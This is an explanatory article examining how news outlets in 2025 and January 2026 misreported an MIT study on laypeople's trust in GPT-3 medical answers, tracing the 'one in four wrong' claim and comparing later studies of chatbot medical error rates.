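# News coverage in January 2026 of the MIT study on trust in AI medical advice

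## The MIT study in outline

In late January 2026, the New York Post and news outlets in Greece, the Gulf and India reported that people trust medical advice from artificial intelligence (AI) over advice from doctors, even when the AI is wrong. They credited the finding to a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study had come out eight months earlier and used an AI model older than ChatGPT. Its result was also narrower than the coverage claimed, because it found that people who did not know who had written an answer rated inaccurate AI answers about the same as doctors' answers.

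### Authors, dates and journal

Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn, Chethan Sarabu, Guillermo Cecchi and Pattie Maes wrote the paper, "People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy". The project belongs to the MIT Media Lab, which works on how people and technology interact. The authors' other affiliations are Stanford, Cornell Tech, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and IBM Research.

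Earlier research on AI in medicine had mostly looked at how well models perform, such as whether they can pass a licensing exam or how clinicians grade their answers. In a 2023 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, John Ayers, Adam Poliak and colleagues had experts compare ChatGPT's replies to patients with physicians' replies, and the experts rated the chatbot's higher for both quality and empathy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues argued in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) that this research left out the people who would receive the advice. They wanted to know whether people without medical training can tell an AI answer from a doctor's, how such people rate the two, and whether knowing the source changes the rating. They were most interested in inaccurate answers, since a patient reading one at home has no expert at hand to catch the mistake.

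The journal NEJM AI received the manuscript in June 2023. The authors posted a preprint, a public version released before journal publication, in August 2024. The journal accepted the paper in October 2024 and published it on 13 May 2025, when the experiments were already about two years old. The psychology news site PsyPost had covered the study in October 2025, before the January 2026 coverage, in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025).

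NEJM AI is a separate journal from the New England Journal of Medicine, though the two are easy to confuse. NEJM Group, a division of the Massachusetts Medical Society, publishes both. The New England Journal of Medicine dates from 1812, according to NEJM Group. Its editors announced NEJM AI in March 2023 in the article *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023), which described a coming forum for evidence and discussion on medical AI. NEJM AI launched on 12 December 2023, six months after the MIT team submitted its paper.

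NEJM AI is a separate journal from the New England Journal of Medicine. NEJM Group's launch announcement, *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), describes it as a peer-reviewed monthly. Its editor-in-chief is Isaac Kohane, founding chair of the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School (Harvard Medical School, *HMS Biomedical Informatics Pioneer Named Editor-in-Chief of New AI Journal*). Kohane promised "the same rigorous standards as our flagship journal". Eric Rubin edits the New England Journal of Medicine and is editor-in-chief of the group's publications as a whole.

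### How the study worked

The MIT team generated the AI answers with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, using a version called text-davinci-002 that predates ChatGPT. A large language model learns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It can produce a fluent, confident answer that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. The team left the settings at their defaults, including a "temperature" of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0.7 the same question can get a somewhat different answer on a second try.

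The researchers took 150 anonymous patient questions, divided equally among six areas of medicine, from HealthTap, an online health service where registered physicians answer questions on a forum. Each question already had a doctor's answer, and the researchers used GPT-3 to generate another. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, rated the accuracy of the AI answers as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an AI answer as high-accuracy if it received no "no" and at most two "maybes", and as low-accuracy if most of its ratings were "maybe" or "no". They then picked 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding study volunteers. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each, and 294 of the 300 passed the screening and attention checks.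 Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn at random from the 90. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source. In the third, they rated answers under a label that credited all of them to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the actual source.

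Two features of this design matter for interpreting the headlines. Participants judged one answer at a time, so nobody had to choose between a doctor's advice and an AI's. The researchers also sorted only the AI answers by accuracy and kept all the doctors' answers, good and bad, in one group.

In one of the study's questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air gets trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the condition is usually caused by a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the air from around it. GPT-3 answered, perhaps more politely, that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. A reader without medical training has little basis for choosing between the two answers.

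The doctors' answers were also forum posts. They averaged 47 words, against 40 to 44 for the AI answers, and some were visibly hasty. A reply to an American football player who wanted to tape his fingers contains several typing errors. The study therefore compares GPT-3 with physicians typing short replies to strangers, and it does not show how GPT-3 would have fared against a doctor seeing a patient in person.

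### Blind evaluation, ratings and significance

In a blind evaluation, judges are not told whether a doctor or an AI wrote each answer, so that their opinion of the source does not affect their judgement of the text. Participants in the first two experiments worked blind, but the four physicians who set the accuracy groups were told that every answer came from an AI. To check the effect of this, Shekar and colleagues later had six more physicians judge a mixture of doctors' and AI answers blind, while three of the original four rated the doctors' answers knowing that doctors had written them. Each answer received three ratings under each condition, so the team could compare physicians' ratings of the same text with and without its label.

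Participants answered most questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rating statements such as "The given response is trustworthy." In the second and third experiments, they used this scale to rate how well they understood the question and the answer, how trustworthy, complete and satisfactory the answer was, and whether they would look for more information, follow the advice or seek medical attention. They judged whether the answer was valid with a yes or no. A higher rating is not always more favorable, since someone who strongly agrees that they would need to search for more information probably found the answer inadequate.

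The researchers averaged these numbers for each type of answer and compared the averages. Averages from a sample nearly always differ a little, if only because one group of answers happened to have more generous readers. A difference is statistically significant when it is too large to explain easily by chance. Researchers usually test this with the P value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. By convention, they call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

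In the second experiment, participants' trust averaged 3.85 out of 5 for doctors' answers and 4.06 for low-accuracy AI answers. The 0.21-point difference was not statistically significant (P was about 0.16), so the result does not establish that participants trusted the low-accuracy AI answers more, or that they trusted the two equally. There may be a real difference of that size that the study, with roughly 300 ratings for each type of answer, was too small to confirm.

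Shekar and colleagues calculated that P value with a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical model that allows for related ratings. Each participant rated ten answers, and each answer had about eight to twelve raters. The ratings were therefore not independent, because some people are more trusting than others and some answers are clearer. The researchers also adjusted the P values upward because they were comparing three types of answer with one another, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that a chance difference will look real.

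### What the authors concluded

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* mainly warns that increased trust in inaccurate AI advice "can lead to misdiagnosis and harmful consequences for individuals seeking help", as the summary on the MIT Media Lab's website puts it. It recommends that developers and health services involve medical professionals wherever AI gives medical advice. The preprint also suggests that AI, under careful monitoring, could help doctors reach more people, because its answers are easy to understand.

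The wording became a little more cautious between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint's abstract said that low-accuracy AI answers performed very similarly to doctors' answers, "if not more". The MIT Media Lab summary of the published paper leaves out "if not more". The title also lost a phrase about people viewing AI answers as being as valid as doctors'. It kept the word "overtrust", which means that participants trusted low-accuracy answers more than the authors think such answers deserve, not that they trusted AI more than doctors.

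Harm can only be inferred from these ratings. The physicians scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite their claims were, but not for how dangerous it would be to act on them. Nobody in the experiments acted on the answers.

### The limits the authors admit

The first limitation the authors list is the age of the model, GPT-3. They accept that newer models may make fewer of the errors that worried them, but they find it concerning that an old model's weak answers already convinced people. They also expect their findings to apply to later systems, because these share GPT-3's basic architecture and training methods and still produce false statements. That is a fair reason to think that newer models still make some mistakes, but an experiment with GPT-3 alone cannot show how many they make or how readers respond to the way they write.

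The participants read other people's questions and pretended to be the person asking, without the worry or the knowledge of their own condition that a real patient would have. The wording of the questionnaire is another problem, which the authors do not list. Participants read the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question" before they rated whether they would look for more information, follow the advice or seek medical attention. Someone who agreed to follow an AI answer in the second experiment was therefore picturing a conversation with a doctor. This may have raised the scores for all three types of answer, and it makes them a doubtful guide to whether people would follow advice they knew came from a chatbot.

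The sample was also young. Of the 294 people in the analysis, 250 were between 18 and 49 and only eight were 65 or older, so the results provide very little evidence about older people, who tend to have the most medical questions. All the participants were fluent in English, and Shekar and colleagues note that people who sign up for online research may be more at ease with technology than the general public.

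Each exchange consisted of one question and one answer. A doctor in a clinic would normally ask about symptoms, history and medicines before giving advice, and chatbot users can ask the chatbot to explain or correct itself. The experiments included neither, and the authors suggest that later research should examine the effect of such context.

Finally, they mention that only four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. They do not consider this serious, because they reduced the scores to two groups. Two broad groups hide small disagreements between raters, but one physician's vote could still change the group of an answer near the boundary. An answer with two "maybes" and two "yeses" counted as high-accuracy, but with three "maybes" it counted as low-accuracy.

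## What the news outlets published

The main claim of the January 2026 coverage had been published five months earlier. A technology news article dated 18 August 2025 had the headline "Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors - even when it's wrong, study finds". The trade site Digital Health Insights used nearly the same words in November 2025.

### The August 2025 article

JikGuard, a company that sells anti-cheating software to game makers, has a copy of *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025) on its website. The copy doesn't name the writer or the outlet that first published the article.

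The writer began with the shortage of doctors in the United States, citing Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School. Kohane had written that many large hospitals in Massachusetts were refusing new patients, although the state has the most doctors per head, and that many people were already asking AI for medical advice. The writer did not mention that Kohane edits NEJM AI, which published the MIT study, and wrongly said the study appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine.

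The article described the experiments in more detail than the other 2025 reports discussed here. The writer named GPT-3, called it "older", explained how physicians had sorted its answers by accuracy, and described all three experiments, including the random labels in the third. The article also covered the later test in which physicians rated AI answers lower for accuracy when they knew the source, but not when they didn't. The writer concluded from this that even doctors cannot tell AI from a human. That goes too far, because a physician can rate two answers equally accurate and still recognize which one came from AI.

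The headline has a similar problem. The writer quoted the finding that low-accuracy answers "performed very comparably with the doctors' responses", but a few paragraphs later wrote in summary that people tend to trust AI answers more than doctors' answers, even when the AI answers are of low quality.

In the preprint's abstract, Shekar and colleagues reported that participants rated only the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above doctors' answers. The August writer left out "high-accuracy" and reported that participants found "the AI responses" significantly more trustworthy, which made the preference seem to cover the inaccurate answers too.

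The August article quotes the researchers calling participants' ratings of low-accuracy answers "comparable with, if not superior to" those of doctors' answers. A journalist who relied on that passage could reasonably have thought the headline was fair, although the difference in trust between the two groups of answers was not statistically significant.

The article ended with evidence in AI's favor from a Nature Medicine study by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Physicians working on simulated cases scored higher with help from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, than with conventional resources. The article also quoted Kohane asking whether researchers should compare the health of patients who use AI with outcomes in a system that is short of primary-care doctors. The MIT experiments did not address that comparison, which may be the more useful one for someone who cannot get an appointment.

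### PsyPost and Digital Health Insights

The PsyPost report of 10 October 2025 distinguished between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers. Hedrih wrote that participants preferred AI answers, but explained in the next sentence that they rated the high-accuracy ones best and gave the low-accuracy ones and the doctors' answers similar ratings. The headline used the word "overtrust" from the paper's title and did not compare AI with doctors. The report did not mention MIT.

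Hedrih also cautioned, as the August article had not, that doctors usually answer questions on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than to give the best or most thorough answer they can. A study in which doctors were clearly trying to do their best might produce different results.

On 3 November 2025, Digital Health Insights published *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors*. The headline ended with "even when it's wrong", and the byline was "admin". The opening paragraph said that 300 people who did not know the source of the advice "consistently rated" AI answers as more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than doctors' answers, even when the AI was incorrect. The article later quoted the researchers as saying that low-accuracy answers performed "very similarly to doctors' responses", which contradicts the opening.

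The opening was also wrong about the design, since participants in the third experiment saw a label naming a source. The article itself later reported that participants in that experiment who were told an answer came from a "doctor assisted by AI" did not rate it higher than one credited to a doctor alone.

Two other passages went beyond what the study measured. The article attributed the effect to AI's smooth, jargon-free explanations, which sound authoritative. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the style of the answers while keeping their content the same. The article also said participants had a strong tendency to "pursue unnecessary care or unsafe treatments", but they had only rated what they would do if the question were theirs.

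Digital Health Insights cited a 2023 study in PLOS Digital Health in which 52 percent of respondents, when asked directly, preferred a human doctor for diagnosis and treatment. The study also found that acceptance of AI rose sharply when primary-care physicians endorsed it. The article pointed out that American regulations do not fit chatbots that give medical advice well. The Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology and other imaging, under rules written for software that does not change after approval.

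| Date | Report | AI model | Journal named | Claim about inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* | GPT-3, described as "older" | New England Journal of Medicine | People trust them more than doctors' answers |
| 10 October 2025 | Hedrih, PsyPost | GPT-3 | NEJM AI | People rate them about the same as doctors' answers |
| 3 November 2025 | *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* | Not named | NEJM AI | People prefer them to doctors' answers |

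All three reports quoted the researchers, and none credited another news outlet. The August writer quoted long passages from the paper, including the text of a label and a sentence about participants' confidence. Hedrih's summary of the results followed the abstract closely. The August and November headlines are very similar, but this is weak evidence of copying because "even when it's wrong" is an obvious way to shorten "despite low accuracy".

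### January 2026

The Indian news site NewsBytes, which had covered the study in August 2025, had another article on it online by 25 January 2026. The January article's web address includes the words "humans prefer medical advice from AI bots", which may come from an earlier version of the headline or from another outlet's headline. The words also imply that participants chose between a doctor and an AI, which none of them did.

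NewsBytes reported the study alongside stories of patients who were harmed after following a chatbot's advice. One was a Moroccan man who tried to treat a growth himself, and another replaced table salt with sodium bromide. Neither case comes from the MIT study, in which nobody acted on any advice. None of the three 2025 reports in the table mentions either case.

The same two cases appear in an undated Vice article about people who ended up in the emergency room after asking AI for medical advice. Vice did not mention the MIT study. It credited the New York Post with a remark by Darren Lebl of the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York, who said that many patients challenge their doctors with something they got from AI. Lebl added that about a quarter of these recommendations are made up, which resembles the claim that one in four AI medical answers is wrong.

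Vice credited the Post for Lebl's remark, so the Post published it first, but the remark may not have come from the Post's January report on the study. Vice also cited chatbot research that it said was published "this year". If Vice was writing in 2025, the Post first printed the remark in an article that predates the January coverage, and may have used it again in January.

The patient cases are harder to trace. Vice did not credit them to the Post, and said doctors had documented the sodium bromide poisoning in a medical journal, Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. NewsBytes and Vice could each have found that case through the journal or through other news reports. Both chose the same two cases, which suggests a common source in the press but does not show which one. The dates don't show who copied whom either, since the outlets in New York, Greece, the Gulf and India all published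 in late January.

Vice cited research from "this year" that found most major chatbots no longer show a medical disclaimer with their health answers. *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, by O'Donnell in MIT Technology Review, covered research on the same subject and included comments from Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT study's authors. Pataranutaporn, who had not worked on the disclaimer research, said that dropping the warnings would make people worry less about false medical advice. "It's increasing the usage," he said. His explanation is about how companies present their chatbots, which the MIT experiments did not test.

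## Where the claim that one in four AI medical answers is wrong comes from

The claim that one in four AI medical answers is wrong, which circulated with the January coverage, probably comes from Darren Lebl's remark to the New York Post, though he was talking about AI recommendations with no real publication behind them. The claim is not a result of the MIT study, and none of the study's figures for the accuracy of GPT-3's answers is close to a quarter.

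### What Lebl said

Lebl is research service chief of spine surgery at the Hospital for Special Surgery. When AI Goes Wrong, a website that collects AI failures, quotes more of his remark than Vice did. Lebl said that patients using "let's say, ChatGPT" do not necessarily get "a real, scientific recommendation with an actual publication behind it". He then said, "About a quarter of them were … made up." The ellipsis appears on the website and may mark a pause or missing words.

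Lebl doesn't describe a test in this passage or give a number of questions or answers, and mentions ChatGPT only as an example of a program a patient might use. "Them" could refer to the recommendations or to the publications behind them. Lebl speaks of patients and their printouts in the present tense, so the past tense suggests that somebody had already finished a count.

Lebl's remark probably refers to *The double-edged sword of generative AI*, a study that The Spine Journal published online in March 2025, ten months before the January coverage. Researchers put 33 questions from the North American Spine Society's guidelines to two free chatbots, Claude and Gemini. They compared the answers with the guidelines and looked up every reference the chatbots cited. Of the 254 references, 61 (24.0 percent) did not exist. The study's subject, date and percentage all match the remark, but Lebl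 did not name the study. If this is the right study, "them" meant references, and the programs did not include ChatGPT.

Vice repeated Lebl's figure of a quarter but left out the words about publications, reporting that a quarter of the "recommendations" were simply made up. That could then be misread as a quarter of AI's medical answers being wrong. NewsBytes ended its January article on the MIT study with Lebl's remark, where a reader could easily take it for one of the study's findings. The remark is the likely source of "one in four", but an editor could have arrived at the figure some other way.

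### Made-up references and wrong answers

A reference can be false while the advice it supports is sound. In *The double-edged sword of generative AI*, the researchers used a five-point scale to score how well each answer agreed with the spine society's guideline. The average was 3.5, which they considered acceptable, even though almost a quarter of the references were fabricated. A chatbot can also cite a real article but misreport its contents.

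Language models fabricate references because a reference has a predictable form, with surnames, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers, and a model can fill in that form with likely words whether or not the article exists. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references for neurocritical care, found that many fabricated references had plausible authors and well-known journals. Readers could not tell them from real ones without searching several databases. A doctor who relies on a clinical trial that never took place has no evidence for the advice, even if the advice turns out to be good. The paper separates fabricated references from small mistakes, such as a misspelled author's name, which do not change how much weight a doctor should give the article.

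The 24 percent is also a share of references, not of answers. Claude and Gemini gave 66 answers between them, with an average of almost four references each. If the 61 fabricated references had been spread at random, about two-thirds of the answers would have contained at least one, but the share would have been much smaller if they had been clustered in a few answers. So the 24 percent would not support even a headline saying that one in four answers cites a made-up article.

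The rate of fabrication has also varied widely. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* combined six early studies of ChatGPT and found that 51 percent of 732 citations were fabricated, with rates in individual studies ranging from 17 to 69 percent. In the neurocritical care study, the rates were 27 percent for GPT and 50 percent for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

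A newer OpenAI model did much better. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders ran 350 queries about 70 recommendations in orthopedics and collected 2,736 references. About 7 percent were fabricated. But smaller errors remained common, and only 49 percent of the references were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 queries produced references that were all free of errors. Lebl's "quarter" may therefore have been a fair figure for two chatbots answering spine questions, but it does not apply to AI in general, even for references.

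### How the physicians scored GPT-3's answers

Before any of the participants in the MIT study read GPT-3's answers, the researchers asked the four physicians whether all the information in each answer was accurate. "Yes" meant everything was accurate and up to date. "Maybe" meant some of the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the patient's situation. "No" meant the answer included inaccurate information.

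Shekar and colleagues gave each "yes" rating 3 points, each "maybe" 2 and each "no" 1, then added up the four physicians' points for each answer, for a total between 4 and 12. They classified answers with 10 or more points as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy.

If three physicians rated an answer "yes" and the fourth rated it "maybe", the total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11, and the answer is high-accuracy. If all four rated it "maybe", the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the answer is low-accuracy, although no physician found anything inaccurate in it. The table shows these two cases and two others.

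| The four ratings | Total | Group by total | Physicians who found inaccurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, maybe | 11 | High-accuracy | None |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 10 | High-accuracy | One |
| maybe, maybe, maybe, maybe | 8 | Low-accuracy | None |
| yes, yes, no, no | 8 | Low-accuracy | Two |

The paper is inconsistent about answers with three "yes" ratings and one "no". Their total of 10 puts them in the high-accuracy group, but the authors also wrote that high-accuracy answers had no "no" ratings. If the authors sorted answers by total alone, the high-accuracy group could include some that one physician considered partly wrong.

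Of the 150 answers, 84 (56.0 percent) were high-accuracy and 66 (44.0 percent) were low-accuracy. The researchers called about 53 of the low-accuracy answers "medium" (35.3 percent of all 150) and about 13 "poor" (8.7 percent of all 150).

### Why neither 44 percent nor 8.7 percent is an error rate

Replacing "one in four" with "44 percent" would also be a mistake, because the low-accuracy group mixes answers that physicians thought were wrong with answers they thought were debatable. Much medical advice is debatable or depends on the patient, and a short forum question often leaves out details a doctor would need. A physician could rate a sensible general answer "maybe" for that reason alone.

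The 8.7 percent looks more like a rate of wrong answers because it leaves out the "medium" group. But it still depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for the total scores, and readers can't tell from a total how many physicians found a mistake. As the table shows, a total of 8 points can mean that none of them did or that half of them did. Calculating an actual error rate would require a rule for when an answer counts as wrong, such as when at least two physicians found inaccurate information in it.

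The 150 questions were split equally among six areas of medicine, which gave the experiment a useful spread but does not reflect how often people ask about each area. Even if the questions had been a random sample of what people ask, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 5 to 14 percent for the share of poor answers and 36 to 52 percent for the share of low-accuracy ones, and neither range includes one in four.

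The later blind evaluation suggests that knowing the source lowered the physicians' ratings. The physicians also did not rate the doctors' replies from HealthTap in the original evaluation, so there was no figure for human answers to compare with the 44 percent.

The physicians scored completeness separately from accuracy. To explain why, Shekar and colleagues gave the example of an answer that recommends a correct treatment but leaves out other possible ones. A physician who might otherwise hesitate to call such an answer accurate could rate it accurate but incomplete. This makes the accuracy ratings cleaner, but it also means an answer could enter the high-accuracy group while missing something the patient needed to know.

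The split gave participants AI answers of clearly different quality, as the experiments required. The researchers drew equally from the two groups, so the 44 percent does not apply to the AI answers that participants read either.

### Error rates for newer models

Several teams have since measured how often newer models give bad medical answers. Their results range from about 3 percent to about 50 percent, mostly because the teams asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

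One result does come close to one in four. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a competition called a Diagnose-a-thon, in which 34 students and employees of the university submitted 212 prompts with the chatbots' answers. The prompts described real or imaginary health concerns, and participants could write as a patient or a doctor. They chose among ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Nine board-certified physicians rated the answers and found that 76.2 percent provided accurate information, which leaves 23.8 percent that did not.

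The study's figure is close to one in four by coincidence. The researchers were due to present the study at a conference in June 2026, five months after the January coverage, and they counted inaccurate answers, whereas Lebl spoke of made-up material.

The competition was closer to normal chatbot use than an exam, because people chose their own questions and models. But it awarded prizes for the most accurate answers and for the answer most likely to cause harm, so some participants had a reason to seek unusually good or bad answers. The models did well in obstetrics and gynecology and in ear, nose and throat medicine, and worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. More specific prompts got more accurate answers.

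Penn State also reports that the chatbots had roughly double the error rate of human physicians. The physicians in the competition graded answers but did not write their own, so this comparison is weaker than one in which doctors and chatbots answer the same 212 prompts. The researchers then tried to improve the models by training them further on medical textbooks, guidelines and research articles. A panel of seven physicians and trainees preferred the original versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no significant preference between the two versions of ChatGPT.

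A study in BMJ Open produced a much higher figure. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject judged the 250 answers. They called an answer problematic if a reader without medical training who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

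Half of the answers met that definition. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 75 of the 250 answers (30 percent) were "somewhat" problematic and 49 (19.6 percent) were "highly" problematic. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of possible replies. They were strongest on vaccines and cancer, and weakest on nutrition and athletic performance. They nearly always sounded confident, and refused to answer only twice.

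The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and wrote questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it raises the failure rate, so the figure of one half is not an estimate of how often chatbots give problematic answers in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are. The models were also more than a year old when the study came out in April 2026.

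The most recent large test used models available in the middle of 2026. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, from 100 real electronic consultations, in which a physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient and the specialist replies using only the medical record. For each case, the researchers listed many things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists rated how far the benefit of each action outweighed its harm. The benchmark has 4,249 possible actions and 12,747 ratings, three for each action.

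This method catches both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something the patient needs. The revised paper reports tests, run mainly in May and June 2026, of 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. The MIT study's accuracy ratings would have missed many such errors because its physicians scored completeness separately.

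The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Among the most widely used general models, rates ranged from 8.9 percent for GPT 5.5 to 24.5 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*. They describe the highest rate as "almost one in four". This is the third time the fraction has appeared, again with a different meaning. This result could not have been the source of the January claim, because the researchers ran the tests months later.

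Klaus and MacCarthy present these numbers as the rate at which chatbots give potentially harmful medical advice, but the numbers come from cases that physicians wrote for specialists, in medical language, about problems difficult enough to need a second opinion. A member of the public would usually ask something simpler, which would lower the error rate, but describe it less well, which would raise it. Even within the benchmark, every model did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice.

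Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing would risk severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. Doing better than inaction is a minimal standard, but the comparison shows how much of the harm in this benchmark comes from missing care, which a phrase like "wrong answers" does not suggest.

A better comparison is with doctors. In a randomized study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with access to AI but still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they often left out useful suggestions the AI had made. The scores counted missing recommendations as well as harmful ones, so doctors who wrote brief plans could lose points for steps they would have taken in practice.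 Even so, the result makes it hard to conclude from the models' error rates that any doctor would give patients safer advice.

The closest figure for questions that patients actually ask is lower than one in four. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5 to 13 percent of chatbot answers to such questions were unsafe. The share with any error was probably higher, since an answer can be wrong without being unsafe.

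Physicians cannot check the enormous number of answers that chatbots now give, so the same paper proposes using a panel of AI models to score answers for harm. The paper used this method to score 2,849 answers. It also notes that AI judges can disagree widely about an answer's quality. In an earlier study by Nasser, agreement between such judges was about 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An error rate from a single AI judge could therefore depend more on the choice of judge than on the answers.

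## Did people trust AI's errors over doctors' correct answers?

The MIT study does not show that they did. In its second experiment, participants trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, and the small difference in the AI's favor could be due to chance. The researchers also did not select the doctors' answers for accuracy, so those answers may not all have been correct.

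### The ratings in the second experiment

The second experiment tests the claim most directly, because its 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows the averages from the preprint by Shekar and colleagues. All are on a scale from 1 to 5 except validity, which is the share of "yes" replies.

| Question about the answer | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | P, all three types | P, high-accuracy AI and doctors | P, low-accuracy AI and doctors |
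|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you understand it? | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 | <0.001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Is it trustworthy? | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Is it valid? | 81% | 95% | 87% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| Is it complete and satisfactory? | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Would you look for more information? | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Would you follow the advice? | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0.094 | – | – |
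| Would you seek medical attention? | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 0.26 | – | – |

For each question, the researchers first tested whether the three averages differed by more than chance would readily explain, and compared the types in pairs only if they did. For the last three questions the overall P value was above 0.05, so they did not make the pairwise comparisons, which are marked with dashes.

Readers rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers on trust, validity and completeness. The gap in trust was 0.41 points. Readers did prefer these AI answers, but physicians had already judged them accurate, so the result is not evidence that people prefer AI's errors.

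Low-accuracy AI answers also scored higher on average than doctors' answers on the same three questions, but none of those differences was significant. Based on the P value for trust, the true difference plausibly lies between almost nothing in the doctors' favor and about half a point in the AI's favor. The results are therefore compatible with a modest preference for low-accuracy AI answers, but hardly compatible with readers trusting doctors clearly more.

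Shekar and colleagues note that low-accuracy AI answers scored higher than doctors' answers on average across their measures, though not significantly. Several small differences in the same direction are little more evidence than one here, because the same people rated the same answers on every question, and someone who trusts an answer will usually call it valid and complete as well.

Participants were also about equally willing to follow all three types of answer. A larger study might find a difference, because the P value of 0.094 is not far above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the averages fall in the same order as those for trust. There is less reason to expect a difference in seeking medical attention, where the P value was 0.26.

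Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly above only the doctors' answers. Even Hedrih, who reported the comparison with doctors correctly, wrote that they rated these answers significantly above "the other two types of responses". The mistake is easy to make from the abstract, which describes the high-accuracy answers as "significantly more valid, trustworthy, and complete/satisfactory" without specifying the comparison.

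### Why the result is still worrying

The comparison between high- and low-accuracy AI answers is more troubling than the comparison with doctors. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into these two groups, but participants, who had no medical training, did not reliably tell them apart. They rated their trust in the high-accuracy answers at 4.26 and in the low-accuracy answers at 4.06, a difference that was not significant. The differences in validity (P ≈ 0.12) and completeness (P ≈ 0.18) were not significant either.

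Readers may have noticed some difference. The adjusted P value for trust is 0.1556 both for low-accuracy AI against doctors and for low-accuracy against high-accuracy AI. The two values match because of the correction for multiple comparisons, which multiplies the smallest of the three P values by three and the next by two, leaves the largest alone, and then raises any result that is lower than the one before it. Before the correction, one of the two values must have been about 0.08 and the other between 0.08 and 0.16. These values are weak evidence of a difference, but they don't show that readers saw none.

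Shekar and colleagues warn that patients could find an AI's low-accuracy answers persuasive and act on them, whereas physicians who saw it produce mostly such answers would probably reject it as a source of medical advice. They therefore argue that measuring a model's accuracy is not enough, and that at the least a physician should filter out inaccurate advice before it reaches the patient.

This argument holds even if people don't prefer AI to doctors, because participants judged 87 percent of the low-accuracy answers they read to be valid. Readers who accept that many doubtful answers have little protection against bad advice.

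Stronger evidence for the worry comes from an experiment in which people made decisions, described in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026). Researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who published the study in Nature Medicine, showed non-experts and primary care physicians images of skin conditions, with and without AI assistance. Some of the AI systems explained their predictions, for example with a heat map of the most important parts of the image or with plain-language text from a language model.

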